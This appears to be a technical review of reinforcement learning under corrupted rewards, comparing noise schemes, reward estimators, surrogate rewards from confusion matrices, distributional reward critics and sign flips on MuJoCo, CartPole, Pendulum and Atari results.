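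One of the estimators with fewer inputs, which receives only the state, turned a correct reward into a misspecified one. It averages over the actions taken in a state, so it can't penalize an action for its effort. With no noise, it scored −99.9 on Reacher, far below the random policy's −43.1, and 174 instead of 1,392 on HalfCheetah, but it roughly matched plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. The damage grows with the weight of the control cost, which is 1 on Reacher, 0.1 on HalfCheetah and 0.001 on the other two. Adding the action to the inputs raised the noise-free scores to −6.5 on Reacher and 1,638 on HalfCheetah.

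### Percentage gains over a collapsed baseline

In their main results, Romoff and colleagues report relative gains and not returns:

gain = (estimator − best baseline) / |best baseline − random policy|

The largest gain is 2,044%, on HalfCheetah with 40% uniform replacement. The better of the two baselines scored −305, the random policy −272 and the estimator 368. The percentage is so large because the estimator's 673-point lead over the baseline is divided by the 33 points between the baseline and the random policy. If those two scores had been equal, the gain would have been infinite. The baseline scored worse than the random policy, but the percentage doesn't show this because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference.

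The gain can be small where the estimator does best. At σ = 0.1, the gain on HalfCheetah is 39%, but the estimator reached 1,461 there, more than plain PPO with a clean reward. Averaging gains over tasks can also mislead, because one task can dominate the mean. At 40% uniform replacement, the mean gain is 557%, but it falls to 62% without HalfCheetah.

A steadier measure fixes the scale with two scores that don't depend on the noise:

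(score − random policy) / (clean PPO − random policy)

By this measure, the estimator kept 38% of the clean performance in the case with the 2,044% gain, while plain PPO scored −10%. At σ = 0.1, the estimator scored 104% and plain PPO 75%. The estimator outperformed plain PPO in both cases, but it fully recovered the clean performance only at σ = 0.1.

### Noise relative to the reward scale

Romoff and colleagues' error figures, which suggest that they added noise to the HalfCheetah rewards after scaling them, also show the reward scale on the other tasks. On Hopper under dropout at ε = 0.9, the mean squared error was 0.018, so the mean squared reward was 0.018 / 0.9 = 0.02 and the typical reward was 0.14. A raw Hopper reward is about 1 or more whenever the robot moves forward, so dropout on raw rewards would have given an error of around 0.9 or higher.

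The published errors are good evidence that the noise was added after normalization, though this is still an inference. For uniform replacement on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.4, a mean squared reward of 0.004 predicts an error of 0.4 × (0.004 + 0.333) = 0.135, and the reported value is 0.134. The Gaussian errors equal σ² on the same scale.

| Task | Typical reward after scaling | σ = 0.4 as a multiple of the reward | Clean performance PPO kept at σ = 0.4 |
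|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.17–0.18 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Hopper | 0.14–0.15 | 2.8 | 45% |
| Walker2d | 0.11–0.13 | 3.5 | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.07 | 6 | 8% |

So the same σ was a much harder test on HalfCheetah than on Hopper. Relative noise also explains most of the gap between the schemes on HalfCheetah. The next table lists PPO's HalfCheetah scores in order of relative noise, calculated using a typical reward of 0.065.

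| Relative noise | Scheme | PPO's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Dropout, ε = 0.6 | 1,613 |
| 1.5 | Dropout, ε = 0.7 | 1,232 |
| 1.5 | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 977 |
| 2.0 | Dropout, ε = 0.8 | 1,293 |
| 3.0 | Dropout, ε = 0.9 | 1,239 |
| 3.1 | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 339 |
| 3.1 | Uniform, ε = 0.1 | 293 |
| 4.4 | Dropout, ε = 0.95 | 98 |
| 4.6 | Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 122 |
| 5.0 | Uniform, ε = 0.2 | 55 |
| 6.2 | Gaussian, σ = 0.4 | −131 |
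| 7.0 | Uniform, ε = 0.3 | −164 |
| 9.4 | Uniform, ε = 0.4 | −432 |

Scores fall almost steadily as relative noise rises, whichever scheme produces it. On rewards this small, dropping 90% of them is about as noisy as replacing 10%. The main exception to the trend is that PPO scored about 900 points higher with 90% dropout than with Gaussian noise of the same relative size. If runs varied as much as in Chen and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the difference is about two standard errors, so it may or may not be a real advantage of dropout.

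On HalfCheetah under Gaussian noise, the estimator's mean squared error against the true reward was 0.004 to 0.006, about as large as the mean squared reward. A network that always output zero would have had about the same error, yet agents trained with the estimator learned to run. A mismatch of scale is one possible reason, since an estimate that is off by a constant factor can have a large squared error and still rank policies correctly. Romoff and colleagues measured these errors in a separate test with an estimator they had already trained. According to the documentation of Gymnasium's normalization wrapper, rewards don't scale correctly if the wrapper is new or the policy has just changed.

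### Larger noise with less damage

Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the Gaussian and uniform tests with PPO on the same four tasks, but with much larger Gaussian noise. They also added a version of uniform replacement that draws from the whole range of rewards achievable in the task. Each cell again gives PPO's return first, then the return of PPO with Romoff and colleagues' estimator.

| Corruption | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
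|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,123 / 2,689 | 2,222 / 2,237 | 2,621 / 2,736 | −4.9 / −5.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2,702 / 2,577 | 2,117 / 2,097 | 3,097 / 2,913 | −9.2 / −23.0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.5 | 2,717 / 2,755 | 2,097 / 2,187 | 2,660 / 2,881 | −10.9 / −12.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 2,679 / 2,794 | 1,933 / 1,969 | 2,453 / 2,821 | −10.3 / −15.2 |
| Uniform [−1, 1], ε = 0.1 | 2,859 / 2,705 | 2,212 / 2,135 | 2,889 / 2,570 | −6.5 / −6.5 |
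| Uniform [−1, 1], ε = 0.4 | 2,612 / 2,442 | 1,776 / 2,202 | 2,928 / 2,825 | −9.0 / −8.4 |
| Uniform over reward range, ε = 0.1 | 2,724 / 2,733 | 1,897 / 2,287 | 2,530 / 2,534 | −16.1 / −25.5 |
| Uniform over reward range, ε = 0.4 | 2,434 / 2,401 | 1,936 / 2,129 | 1,511 / 2,219 | −44.5 / −55.8 |

PPO's average score on HalfCheetah over the three Gaussian levels was 2,736, slightly above its clean score of 2,621. The standard errors were more than 200 points at each level, so this difference is not evidence that noise helped. The score fell by 644 points between σ = 1 and σ = 2, nearly two standard errors, so the larger noise may have started to hurt performance.

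The rewards in the two studies were of very different sizes, which could explain why these results differ from the collapse to −131 at σ = 0.4. Chen and colleagues used Spinning Up, an OpenAI teaching library whose PPO does not normalize rewards. A HalfCheetah agent with a return of 2,621 earns about 2.6 points a step, so noise of σ = 2 is about 0.8 times the reward, compared with six times in the earlier study. The effect of reward size is clearer with uniform replacement, because both studies used the same formula with the same ε. At ε = 0.4, PPO scored 2,928 in the study where the relative noise was about 0.85, and −432 in the one where it was about 9.4.

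The estimator's large advantage also mostly disappeared. The estimator has little to filter out when the relative noise is below 1. It still seemed to help when the draws came from HalfCheetah's whole reward range, raising the score at ε = 0.4 from 1,511 to 2,219.

Reacher does not fit this account. The trained arm loses only about 0.1 points a step, so noise of σ = 2 is about twenty times the reward. Yet PPO's score fell only from −4.9 to −10.3. In the earlier study, noise of 2.3 times the reward lowered it from −6.5 to −29.1. Differences in training probably matter too. Chen and colleagues collected 4,000 steps for each of 500 updates, and Romoff and colleagues collected about half as many per update. Spinning Up also stops training on a batch early if the policy has moved too far, which limits how much one noisy batch can change the policy. OpenAI's standard PPO code lacks this feature,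 according to the ICLR Blog Track. Running a single implementation twice, with the noise added before normalization and then after it, would separate the effect of scale from that of the code.

Drawing replacement rewards from the whole range hurt Reacher most. At ε = 0.4, PPO did no better than a random policy, although the noise was probably smaller than at σ = 2. The range runs from roughly −2.4 to 0, so the draws lower the average reward by about half a point per step. Every Reacher episode has 50 steps, so this constant deduction cannot change the ranking of policies. But the arm's observations don't include the time step, so the value network can't account for how many deductions remain, and the resulting errors in the advantage estimates may explain the collapse. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sorts rewards into bins, still scored −8.7.

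Fixed noise on the raw reward also becomes an easier test as agents improve. In *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (Kim, Ki and colleagues, 2026), PPO reached 7,113 on HalfCheetah after five million steps with a clean reward, and the best method reached 15,790. For an agent that earns 15.8 points a step, noise with σ = 2 is only 13% of the reward. Scores also depend almost as much on the PPO implementation as on the algorithm. The ICLR Blog Track lists HalfCheetah scores for PPO from 1,669 to 5,819 in different libraries, and 9,664 for a run of 44 million steps. A noise level is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the size of the reward it corrupts.

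### When zero-mean noise is not neutral

Clipping rewards can make even zero-mean noise reverse the ranking of two policies, but the limits in standard PPO code are too wide for that to matter here. According to the ICLR Blog Track, the code clips scaled rewards to between −10 and 10. For a HalfCheetah reward near 0.07 with noise of σ = 0.4, those limits are about 25 standard deviations away.

Atari training programs clip much harder, reducing every reward to its sign, and noise added before the clipping can preserve some of the differences that would otherwise be lost. Without noise, rewards of 1 and 3 both become 1, so the agent cannot tell them apart. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the reward of 1 sometimes turns negative and averages 0.68 after clipping, while the reward of 3 averages 0.997.

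Taking a maximum over noisy values is a more common source of bias. Many algorithms, though not PPO, estimate the value of several actions and use the highest estimate, which favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. When training their value network, for instance, Kim and colleagues generate several candidate actions and keep the one with the highest estimated value. If 32 candidates were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of standard deviation s, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 2.1s on average. A neural network's errors are correlated for similar actions, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

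An experimenter can introduce the same bias when choosing among trained policies. With noise of σ = 2 on each reward, the error in the observed return of a 1,000-step episode has a standard deviation of about 63 points. If someone runs 20 equally good policies for one episode each and keeps the one with the highest observed return, that return will overstate the policy's true return by about 118 points on average. Selecting on the true return would avoid the bias, but it would give the method information that the experiment is supposed to hide.

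Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are fairly common, can make averaging useless. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean, and the average of a million draws varies as widely as a single draw. The averaged-reward test then has no r̄ to use, and an estimator trained on squared error has no mean to converge to. Milder cases have a mean but infinite variance, so averages converge slowly. Chen and colleagues guard against outliers by using the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards as the ends of the reward range, but neither their tests nor the 2018 experiments included heavy-tailed noise. A method that copes with Gaussian noise could therefore still fail if a sensor occasionally reports an enormous speed.

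### Noise as an aid to exploration

Reward noise can also help an agent get out of a poor gait. Random errors in the advantages make some actions look better than they are, and PPO shifts its policy towards those actions. This changes the policy's weights, so the agent behaves differently over whole episodes and may find a better gait, whereas ordinary action noise only jitters individual movements.

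*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) turns this into a training method. It adds Gaussian noise to the reward and reduces the standard deviation in a straight line over T training steps:

σ(t) = σ_max − (σ_max − σ_min) × t/T

With σ_max = 1, σ_min = 0 and T = 1,000,000, σ falls to 0.75 after 250,000 steps, and the agent trains on the clean reward from the millionth step onwards. The noise widens the search early in training without interfering with the final refinement. In a corruption experiment, by contrast, the noise usually stays at full strength throughout.

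The best evidence that noise can help in MuJoCo comes from Hopper. PPO's score there rose from 2,123 with a clean reward to about 2,700 with Gaussian noise at all three levels, which Chen and colleagues credit to better exploration. But PPO with the reward estimator gained about as much without added noise, scoring 2,689 on the clean reward. The clean PPO score may have been unusually low, or the estimator's own errors may have acted as exploration noise. Romoff and colleagues saw no benefit from Gaussian noise. Their Hopper agent's score fell from 1,855 to 1,690 at σ = 0.1, where the noise was about 0.7 times the reward, roughly the same relative size as σ = 2 in Chen and colleagues' later study. If better exploration is the cause, noise that fades out during training should help Hopper at least as much as constant noise, since the agent would explore just as widely at the start and could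 then refine its gait on a clean reward.

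## Confusion matrices over discretized rewards

With a confusion matrix, the errors can depend on the size of the reward. For example, small rewards can stay correct while large ones are replaced with small ones, whereas Gaussian noise affects rewards of all sizes in the same way. A confusion matrix can therefore distort the average reward as well as add noise, and whether it changes how policies rank depends on its entries.

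### Two reward levels

Suppose the true reward is either high, r₊, or low, r₋. The flip rate e₊ is the probability that the agent observes r₋ when the true reward is r₊, and e₋ is the probability of the opposite error. (Random sign flips are the case where the levels are 1 and −1 and both rates are equal.) Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, a value whose average equals the true reward. If r̂₊ is the surrogate for an observed r₊ and r̂₋ the surrogate for an observed r₋, this requires

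(1 − e₊) r̂₊ + e₊ r̂₋ = r₊

e₋ r̂₊ + (1 − e₋) r̂₋ = r₋

and the solution is

r̂₊ = ((1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

r̂₋ = ((1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With rewards of 1 and 0, e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, the denominator is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The surrogate then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 when the true reward is 0. In 2025, researchers applied this kind of correction to language-model training, where an automatic checker sometimes rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one.

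With only two reward levels, the uncorrected reward averages 0.8 for a true 1 and 0.1 for a true 0, which is 0.1 + 0.7r. Any two-level matrix gives an increasing linear function of r as long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1. On a task with fixed-length episodes, the flips therefore don't change how policies rank, and the surrogate only undoes a scaling and a constant. On a task with early termination, the constant can change that ranking, and the correction can restore it.

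The correction gets noisier as e₊ + e₋ approaches 1 and fails at exactly 1, where the agent observes r₊ equally often whether the true reward is high or low, so the observed reward carries no information. With both rates at 0.49, the surrogates for 1 and 0 are 25.5 and −24.5. The surrogate still averages to the true reward, but its standard deviation is 25. The formula works again above 1, because an agent that knows the flip rates can learn from a signal that is usually wrong.

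### More levels, and the cost in samples

With M reward levels, the matrix C has an entry for each pair of levels, and the entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes level k when the true level is j. If R is the column of true levels and S the column of surrogates, the averages come out right when CS = R, so

S = C⁻¹R

provided that C has an inverse. With three or more levels, a matrix can do something a two-level matrix with low flip rates can't, which is to put the levels in the wrong order. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and each is correct with probability 0.6 but otherwise turns into one particular wrong level:

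| True reward | Wrong level, 40% of the time | Average observed reward | Surrogate when the agent observes this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.71 |

With this matrix, a true reward of 0 has a higher average observed reward than a true reward of 1, so the reward can be misspecified even on a fixed-length task. The surrogates look odd because an observed 1 is sometimes a displaced 2 and an observed 2 is sometimes a displaced 0, but they average to the true reward. For example, a true reward of 1 is observed as 1 with probability 0.6 and as 0 with probability 0.4, so its average surrogate is 0.6 × 2.43 − 0.4 × 1.14 ≈ 1.

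Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state, converges to the right values with surrogate rewards when the task has finitely many states. They also prove that the number of samples required is at most a multiple of 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of C, which is zero when C has no inverse. For two levels, det(C) = 1 − e₊ − e₋, so 1/det(C)² is 1/0.7² ≈ 2.04 in the first example and 100 when both flip rates are 0.45. In the three-level example, det(C) = 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so 1/det(C)² is about 13.

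The bound can be very loose for larger matrices. If a matrix over six levels moves 70% of rewards evenly to the other five levels, its determinant is 0.16⁵ and the bound's factor is about 91 million. But the surrogates are only 6.25 times as far apart as the true levels, so the variance grows by a factor of about 39.

In the two-level case, the surrogate formula multiplies both the noise and the differences between rewards by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The correction therefore isn't why training needs many samples, since an agent that trains on the uncorrected rewards has to average over the same noise. To limit the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the observed reward with the surrogate, which introduces some bias.

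### The tests on CartPole, Pendulum and Atari

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a pendulum up and holding it upright) and seven Atari games. They did not use MuJoCo locomotion tasks. Most results come from three runs per setting.

In CartPole, every step earns 1 point until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The experimenters turned some of these rewards into −1. The table gives scores for DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. "Averaging" means the agent trained on a running mean of observed rewards, a simple substitute for the reward estimator of Romoff and colleagues.

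| Flip rate | Average observed reward per step | Uncorrected | Averaging | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 187.2 | 181.9 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 173.4 | 182.7 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

The collapse at a flip rate of 0.7 is a case of misspecification. The average reward per step is -0.4, so the best policy under the observed reward drops the pole as soon as possible. Averaging doesn't help because it removes the noise but keeps the negative mean. At the two lower flip rates, the average reward per step is still positive and the ordering of policies doesn't change, so there is little for the correction to fix.

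Estimating the matrix requires repeated observations of each state and action. The method takes the most frequent observed reward for each pair as the true one, then counts how often each presumed true level appears as each observed level. This works only if the true reward is deterministic, since otherwise the method can't distinguish real variation from corruption. In a simple test task, the estimate tracked flip rates that changed during training.

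The success of the estimated matrix at a flip rate of 0.7 is puzzling. At that rate, most observed rewards are −1, so a majority vote should pick −1 as the true reward in nearly every state, and the correction should reinforce the error. The published description does not explain how the algorithm avoids this.

Pendulum has continuous rewards between about −16 and 0, which Wang and colleagues cut into 17 levels. They built the noisy matrices as

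C = (1 − ω)I + ωN

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every reward alone, N is a noise matrix and ω is the weight of the noise. For NAF, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, each row of N consisted of random numbers that add up to 1. NAF scored −4.48 with uncorrected rewards at ω = 0.1 and −0.89 with surrogates. At ω = 0.7, the scores were −7.35 and −2.26. A noise weight of 0.1 can hardly reorder neighbouring levels, so the poor uncorrected score there probably comes from unstable training.

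On Atari, the surrogates usually helped PPO, especially at high noise. At ω = 0.7, PPO scored 126.5 on Phoenix with uncorrected rewards, 4,970.4 with a known matrix and 2,792.1 with an estimated one. If the flips were symmetric, the average observed reward was 0.3 for scoring a point and 0.7 for not scoring, which gave the uncorrected agent a reason to avoid points. It scored 0 on Seaquest at the same noise level. The estimated matrix was less reliable at ω = 0.3, where it lowered the Seaquest score from 408.7 to 262.4.

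The reported average improvement of 757% at ω = 0.7 is calculated from the ratio of total scores across five games. High-scoring games such as Phoenix and Carnival dominate the totals, and the baseline's scores had collapsed, much like those of the baseline behind Romoff and colleagues' percentages.

### Shifting continuous rewards by whole bins

MuJoCo rewards are continuous, so replacing each one with the value of its bin would erase the differences within a bin. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024), an earlier version of their 2025 paper, avoids this with a generalized confusion matrix. The matrix moves a reward by a whole number of bins and keeps its position within the bin.

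The scheme first divides the range from r_min to r_max into n bins of width ℓ and numbers them from 0. It finds the bin y of the true reward, draws a new bin y′ from row y of the matrix, and sets

r′ = r + ℓ(y′ − y)

Suppose rewards run from −2 to 10 and there are six bins of width 2, numbered from 0. A reward of 2.6 lies in bin 2, which covers 2 to 4. If the draw is bin 4, the agent observes 2.6 + 2 × 2 = 6.6, which is still 0.6 above the bottom of its bin. Chen and colleagues show that a confusion matrix of this kind can approximate, to within one bin width, any bounded corruption that depends only on the true reward, so narrower bins allow a closer match.

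### The distributional reward critic

Their remedy is a neural network, the distributional reward critic, that predicts which bin an observed reward is most likely to fall in. It works in five steps:

1. Label every observed reward r′ with its bin y′.
2. Train the network to predict the probability of each label from the state and action.
3. Take the label ŷ with the highest predicted probability as the true bin.
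4. Shift the observed reward back: r̂ = r′ + ℓ(ŷ − y′).
5. Train PPO on r̂.

In the example, the observed reward of 6.6 has label 4. If the critic predicts bin 2, it returns 6.6 + 2 × (2 − 4) = 2.6, which is the true reward.

The critic relies on mode preservation, the condition that the most frequent observed bin for each true bin is the correct one. Under this condition, Chen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network recovers the true reward exactly as the number of samples for each state and action goes to infinity. The three-level matrix above meets the condition because each level is observed correctly 60% of the time, even though the matrix reverses the order of two averages. So the critic can repair some misspecified rewards. If 60% of the rewards in a bin moved to one wrong bin, the critic would learn a noise-free version of the wrong reward.

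The critic must also have the right bins. Five bins of width 2.4 over the same range would put the observed reward of 6.6 in bin 3 and the true reward of 2.6 in bin 1. Shifting the observed reward down by two of these bins gives 1.8, which is 0.8 too low. Using a multiple of the true number of bins avoids this error because every true bin edge is then also an edge of the critic's bins. In a Hopper test with nine true bins, performance peaked when the critic's bin count was a multiple of nine.

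A general version of the critic has to find the number of bins itself. It trains several networks with different bin counts and compares their prediction losses. The loss grows with the bin count while extra bins separate rewards that previously shared a bin, then levels off near the true count. The critic locates this point by a vote among the networks. It also estimates the reward range from recent rewards only. On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, it scored 2,698 when it used the latest 20 batches and 1,668 when it used all past rewards, because poor early rewards kept the estimated range too low.

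The training loss made a large difference too. The 2025 version uses ordinal cross-entropy, a loss that gives more weight to rare samples, in place of ordinary cross-entropy. Averaged over all matrix settings, the critic's returns were:

| Loss | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 2,198.8 | 851.5 | 1,747.6 | −12.2 |
| Ordinal cross-entropy | 2,677.5 | 2,127.3 | 2,058.6 | −7.8 |

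With six bins on HalfCheetah, most early rewards fall in bin 2. Under the ordinary loss, the critic predicted that bin well and the others badly. If it predicts bin 2 for everything, the corrected reward varies only with the original reward's position within its bin. A robot that speeds up enough to enter the next bin loses a bin width of reward, so a correction meant to remove noise misspecifies the reward.

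### The MuJoCo results

The main test covers Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Reacher, with 6, 10 or 16 bins and 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of rewards displaced. That makes 48 settings, each run with 50 seeds. Chen and colleagues count a method as tied for best if it reaches 95% of the best score. The critic with known bins was best or tied in 44 settings, while the strongest alternative, the reward estimator, was best or tied in 11. The general critic was also best or tied in 44, but it was compared only with PPO and the reward estimator.

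These counts favour the critic somewhat, because the corruption has the structure it assumes and the first version is also given the number of bins and the reward range. The general critic's result is therefore more impressive. It also did slightly better than the reward estimator under Gaussian and uniform noise, which lack the binned structure.

The estimator and the critic both remove noise, but the estimator keeps the bias. On average, PPO did about equally well with and without the estimator. If noise had been the only problem, the estimator should have helped more, so the critic's lead suggests that biased averages also hurt performance. This isn't proof, because the two networks also learn in different ways and possibly at different speeds.

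Chen and colleagues could not test the surrogate method with an estimated matrix on MuJoCo, because estimating the matrix requires seeing the same state and action repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had made such repeats possible by dividing CartPole into 80 states and Pendulum into 16,000. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, so dividing each into only ten intervals would give 100 billion states. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the surrogate method the true matrix.

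Even so, the surrogate reward method did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but performed well on Hopper and Reacher. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. The surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so it can't use the state and action to filter out noise as the critic does. Performance also depends strongly on a setting that rescales the rewards, which they describe as not tunable.

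A third reason may be that the surrogate method replaces all the continuous rewards in a bin with one value. When most HalfCheetah rewards fall in a single bin out of six, the agent gets almost no credit for going a little faster within that bin, whereas plain PPO still rewards the extra speed. On Hopper, correcting the average reward could make up for this loss by restoring the proper value of staying upright. But Walker2d episodes also end when the robot falls, and the surrogate method lost there, so this explains only part of the pattern.

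The Pendulum results in the 2024 version show that an agent using a known matrix can perform badly when the matrix is hard to invert. The agent is trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the matrix has 17 bins, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Share displaced | DDPG alone | Reward estimator | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix | Critic, known bins | General critic |
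|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −150 | −147 | −138 | −135 | −151 | −150 |
| 50% | −144 | −150 | −184 | −167 | −148 | −145 |
| 70% | −245 | −348 | −216 | −422 | −144 | −138 |
| 90% | −844 | −879 | −1,413 | −993 | −321 | −622 |

Displacing half the rewards did not hurt plain DDPG. When 90% were displaced, the surrogate method with the true matrix did far worse than no correction. If the displaced rewards spread evenly over the other bins, the surrogate rewards are about 23 times as far apart as the true levels, and a network fitting such large values can easily become unstable.

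### Do these matrices change the policy ordering?

The answer depends on where the displaced rewards go. Suppose first that a share ω leaves each bin and spreads evenly over the other n − 1 bins. All the labels from 0 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2, so the other labels have a mean of (n(n − 1)/2 − y)/(n − 1). The average observed label is therefore

(1 − ω)y + ω(n(n − 1)/2 − y)/(n − 1) = (1 − ωn/(n − 1))y + ωn/2

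For n = 6 and ω = 0.7, the slope is 1 − 0.7 × 6/5 = 0.16. A higher bin still has a higher average, but each step up raises the average by only 16% of the true increase. At ω = 0.1, the slope is 0.88.

The reward within a bin behaves differently. Because the scheme shifts rewards by whole bins, a small increase that stays within the bin raises the average observed reward by its full amount. At the upper edge, the average drops by 84% of a bin width. With the range from −2 to 10, the averages at ω = 0.7 are:

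| True reward | Bin | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 4.10 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 4.42 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 2.94 |
| 8.1 | 5 | 3.90 |

A true reward of 1.9 looks better than one of 2.1, and even −0.1 looks better than 8.1. So evenly spread errors preserve the order of rewards at the same position in different bins, but not the order of all rewards. This gives an agent a reason to hold its speed where the reward stays just below a bin edge, if it can.

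A running robot's reward rises and falls with each stride, which can hide the drops. If a policy's rewards are spread evenly over exactly one bin width, the rises and drops cancel, and the average observed reward is a straight line with slope 0.16. Narrow bins make this more likely, since the robot may cross several edges in a stride with 16 bins but spend most of its time in one bin with six. The same matrix could therefore just add noise for one gait but create a wrong objective for another.

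The matrix pulls all averages towards the middle of the range, which causes another problem when episodes can end early. For example, the two Hopper policies from earlier were A, with 3 points a step for 400 steps, and B, with 1 point a step for 1,000. If the range 0 to 6 is split into six equal bins, then at ω = 0.7 A averages 2.58 observed points a step and B averages 2.26, so their undiscounted returns are 1,032 and 2,260. The return for standing still is now more than twice the return for hopping. At ω = 0.1 the returns are almost equal, at 1,176 and 1,180. With a discount factor of 0.99, A stays ahead in both cases.

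Uneven rows can do more damage. Suppose the probabilities of moving a reward to each wrong bin are random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to add up to ω in each row. With six bins, a normal approximation suggests that the average rewards would be in the wrong order for roughly a third of neighbouring pairs of bins at ω = 0.7, and for about a tenth at ω = 0.5. At ω = 0.1 a reversal is impossible, because the 90% of rewards that stay in their bins outweigh any effect of the 10% that move.

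Chen and colleagues write only that displaced samples move "into other intervals at random", which fits both even and uneven rows. They add that matrices with fewer bins distribute the displaced rewards less evenly. This suggests that the proportions are random, since an even spread would be equally even with six bins or 16. If so, the test at 10% displacement keeps the order of the bins, while many of the matrices at 70% do not. The 44 wins would then come from a mix of noise tolerance tests and misspecification tests, and it would help to report the average observed reward for each bin alongside the scores.

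In every version of the MuJoCo test, the error depends only on the size of the true reward, not on what the robot did to earn it. Two gaits that earn 3 points on every step receive observed rewards from the same distribution, even if one is a proper run and the other a slide on the robot's back. An agent can exploit the matrix by settling for a level of true reward that the matrix overstates, but it can't find a posture or movement that makes the sensor fail. Wang and colleagues describe an extension with a separate matrix for each state, where the hardest matrix to invert determines the bound on the number of samples. This extension would also need enough repeated observations to estimate every matrix. Giving the critic the state and action as inputs doesn't protect it from a sensor that fails consistently in one posture, because the false reward is then the most frequent one in that posture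 and the critic learns it as the true reward.

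## Sign flips

A "sign flip" can mean negating each step's reward at random with probability p, negating every reward, or negating a single term such as forward speed. If p is below one half, random negation only adds noise and shrinks the average reward. Negating every reward reverses the ranking of policies, and negating the speed term rewards running backward.

The table compares them on HalfCheetah, whose reward is forward speed minus 0.1 × effort. Effort is 1.5 at half power and 6 at full power. The entries are average observed rewards per step.

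| Behaviour | True reward | Random flips, p = 0.2 | Random flips, p = 0.7 | Every reward negated | Speed negated | Control cost negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at 2 m/s, half power | 1.85 | 1.11 | −0.74 | −1.85 | −2.15 | 2.15 |
| Still, motors off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrashing on the spot, full power | −0.6 | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Backward at 2 m/s, half power | −2.15 | −1.29 | 0.86 | 2.15 | 1.85 | −1.85 |

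### Random flips

If the agent receives −r with probability p and r otherwise, the average reward is (1 − p)r − pr = (1 − 2p)r. Flipping scales the reward without adding a constant, so for p below 0.5 it preserves the ordering of behaviours, even on Hopper and Walker2d, where an added constant could change it. At p = 0.5 every behaviour averages zero, and above 0.5 the ordering reverses, as in Wang and colleagues' CartPole test at a flip rate of 0.7.

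The variance is 4p(1 − p)r², so the relative noise is

2√(p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)

at any reward scale. Dropout has the same relative noise when it keeps a share (1 − 2p)² of the rewards. Flipping 34% of the signs is therefore about as noisy as dropping 90% of the rewards, and flipping 39% is about as noisy as dropping 95%. In Romoff and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, PPO coped with 90% dropout and collapsed at 95%. If relative noise is what matters, PPO should fail under random flips at around p = 0.39, well before the ordering reverses.

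The noise also depends on how long each sign lasts. For a HalfCheetah policy with a true return of 1,850 and flips at p = 0.2, the observed return averages 1,110 whether the experimenter draws a new sign every step or every episode. But its standard deviation is about 47 with per-step signs and 1,480 with per-episode signs. If the experimenter draws one sign for the whole training run, the flips can't average out within the run, and one run in five trains on a fully negated reward.

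In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) divided the state space into three bins and, with some probability, multiplied all rewards in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each training seed, which also set the starting state, but differed between seeds. They did this on CartPole, on Reacher and on Thrower, a MuJoCo task in which an arm throws a ball into a box.

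With one training seed, the agent learned the random reward. With 100, it could not memorize all the different multipliers, so it mostly learned the true reward, r. The multipliers average zero, so if they affect a share q of the bins, the average reward over many seeds is (1 − q)r. The same rule produces a wrong objective with one seed and something close to noise with 100. On CartPole, the 100-seed agent's performance collapsed when every bin had a random multiplier, as the formula predicts for q = 1. Zhang and colleagues scored the CartPole agents on the original reward, but their warning that Thrower scores at different values of q aren't comparable suggests that they scored those agents on the randomized reward.

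### Negating every reward or one term

Negating every HalfCheetah reward gives the robot points for moving backward and for motor effort, so the best policy runs backward with the motors working as hard as possible. On Hopper, the same change makes a robot that stands still lose one point per step. It could earn points by hopping backward faster than 1 m/s, but it is much easier to fall at once, which ends the episode and stops the losses.

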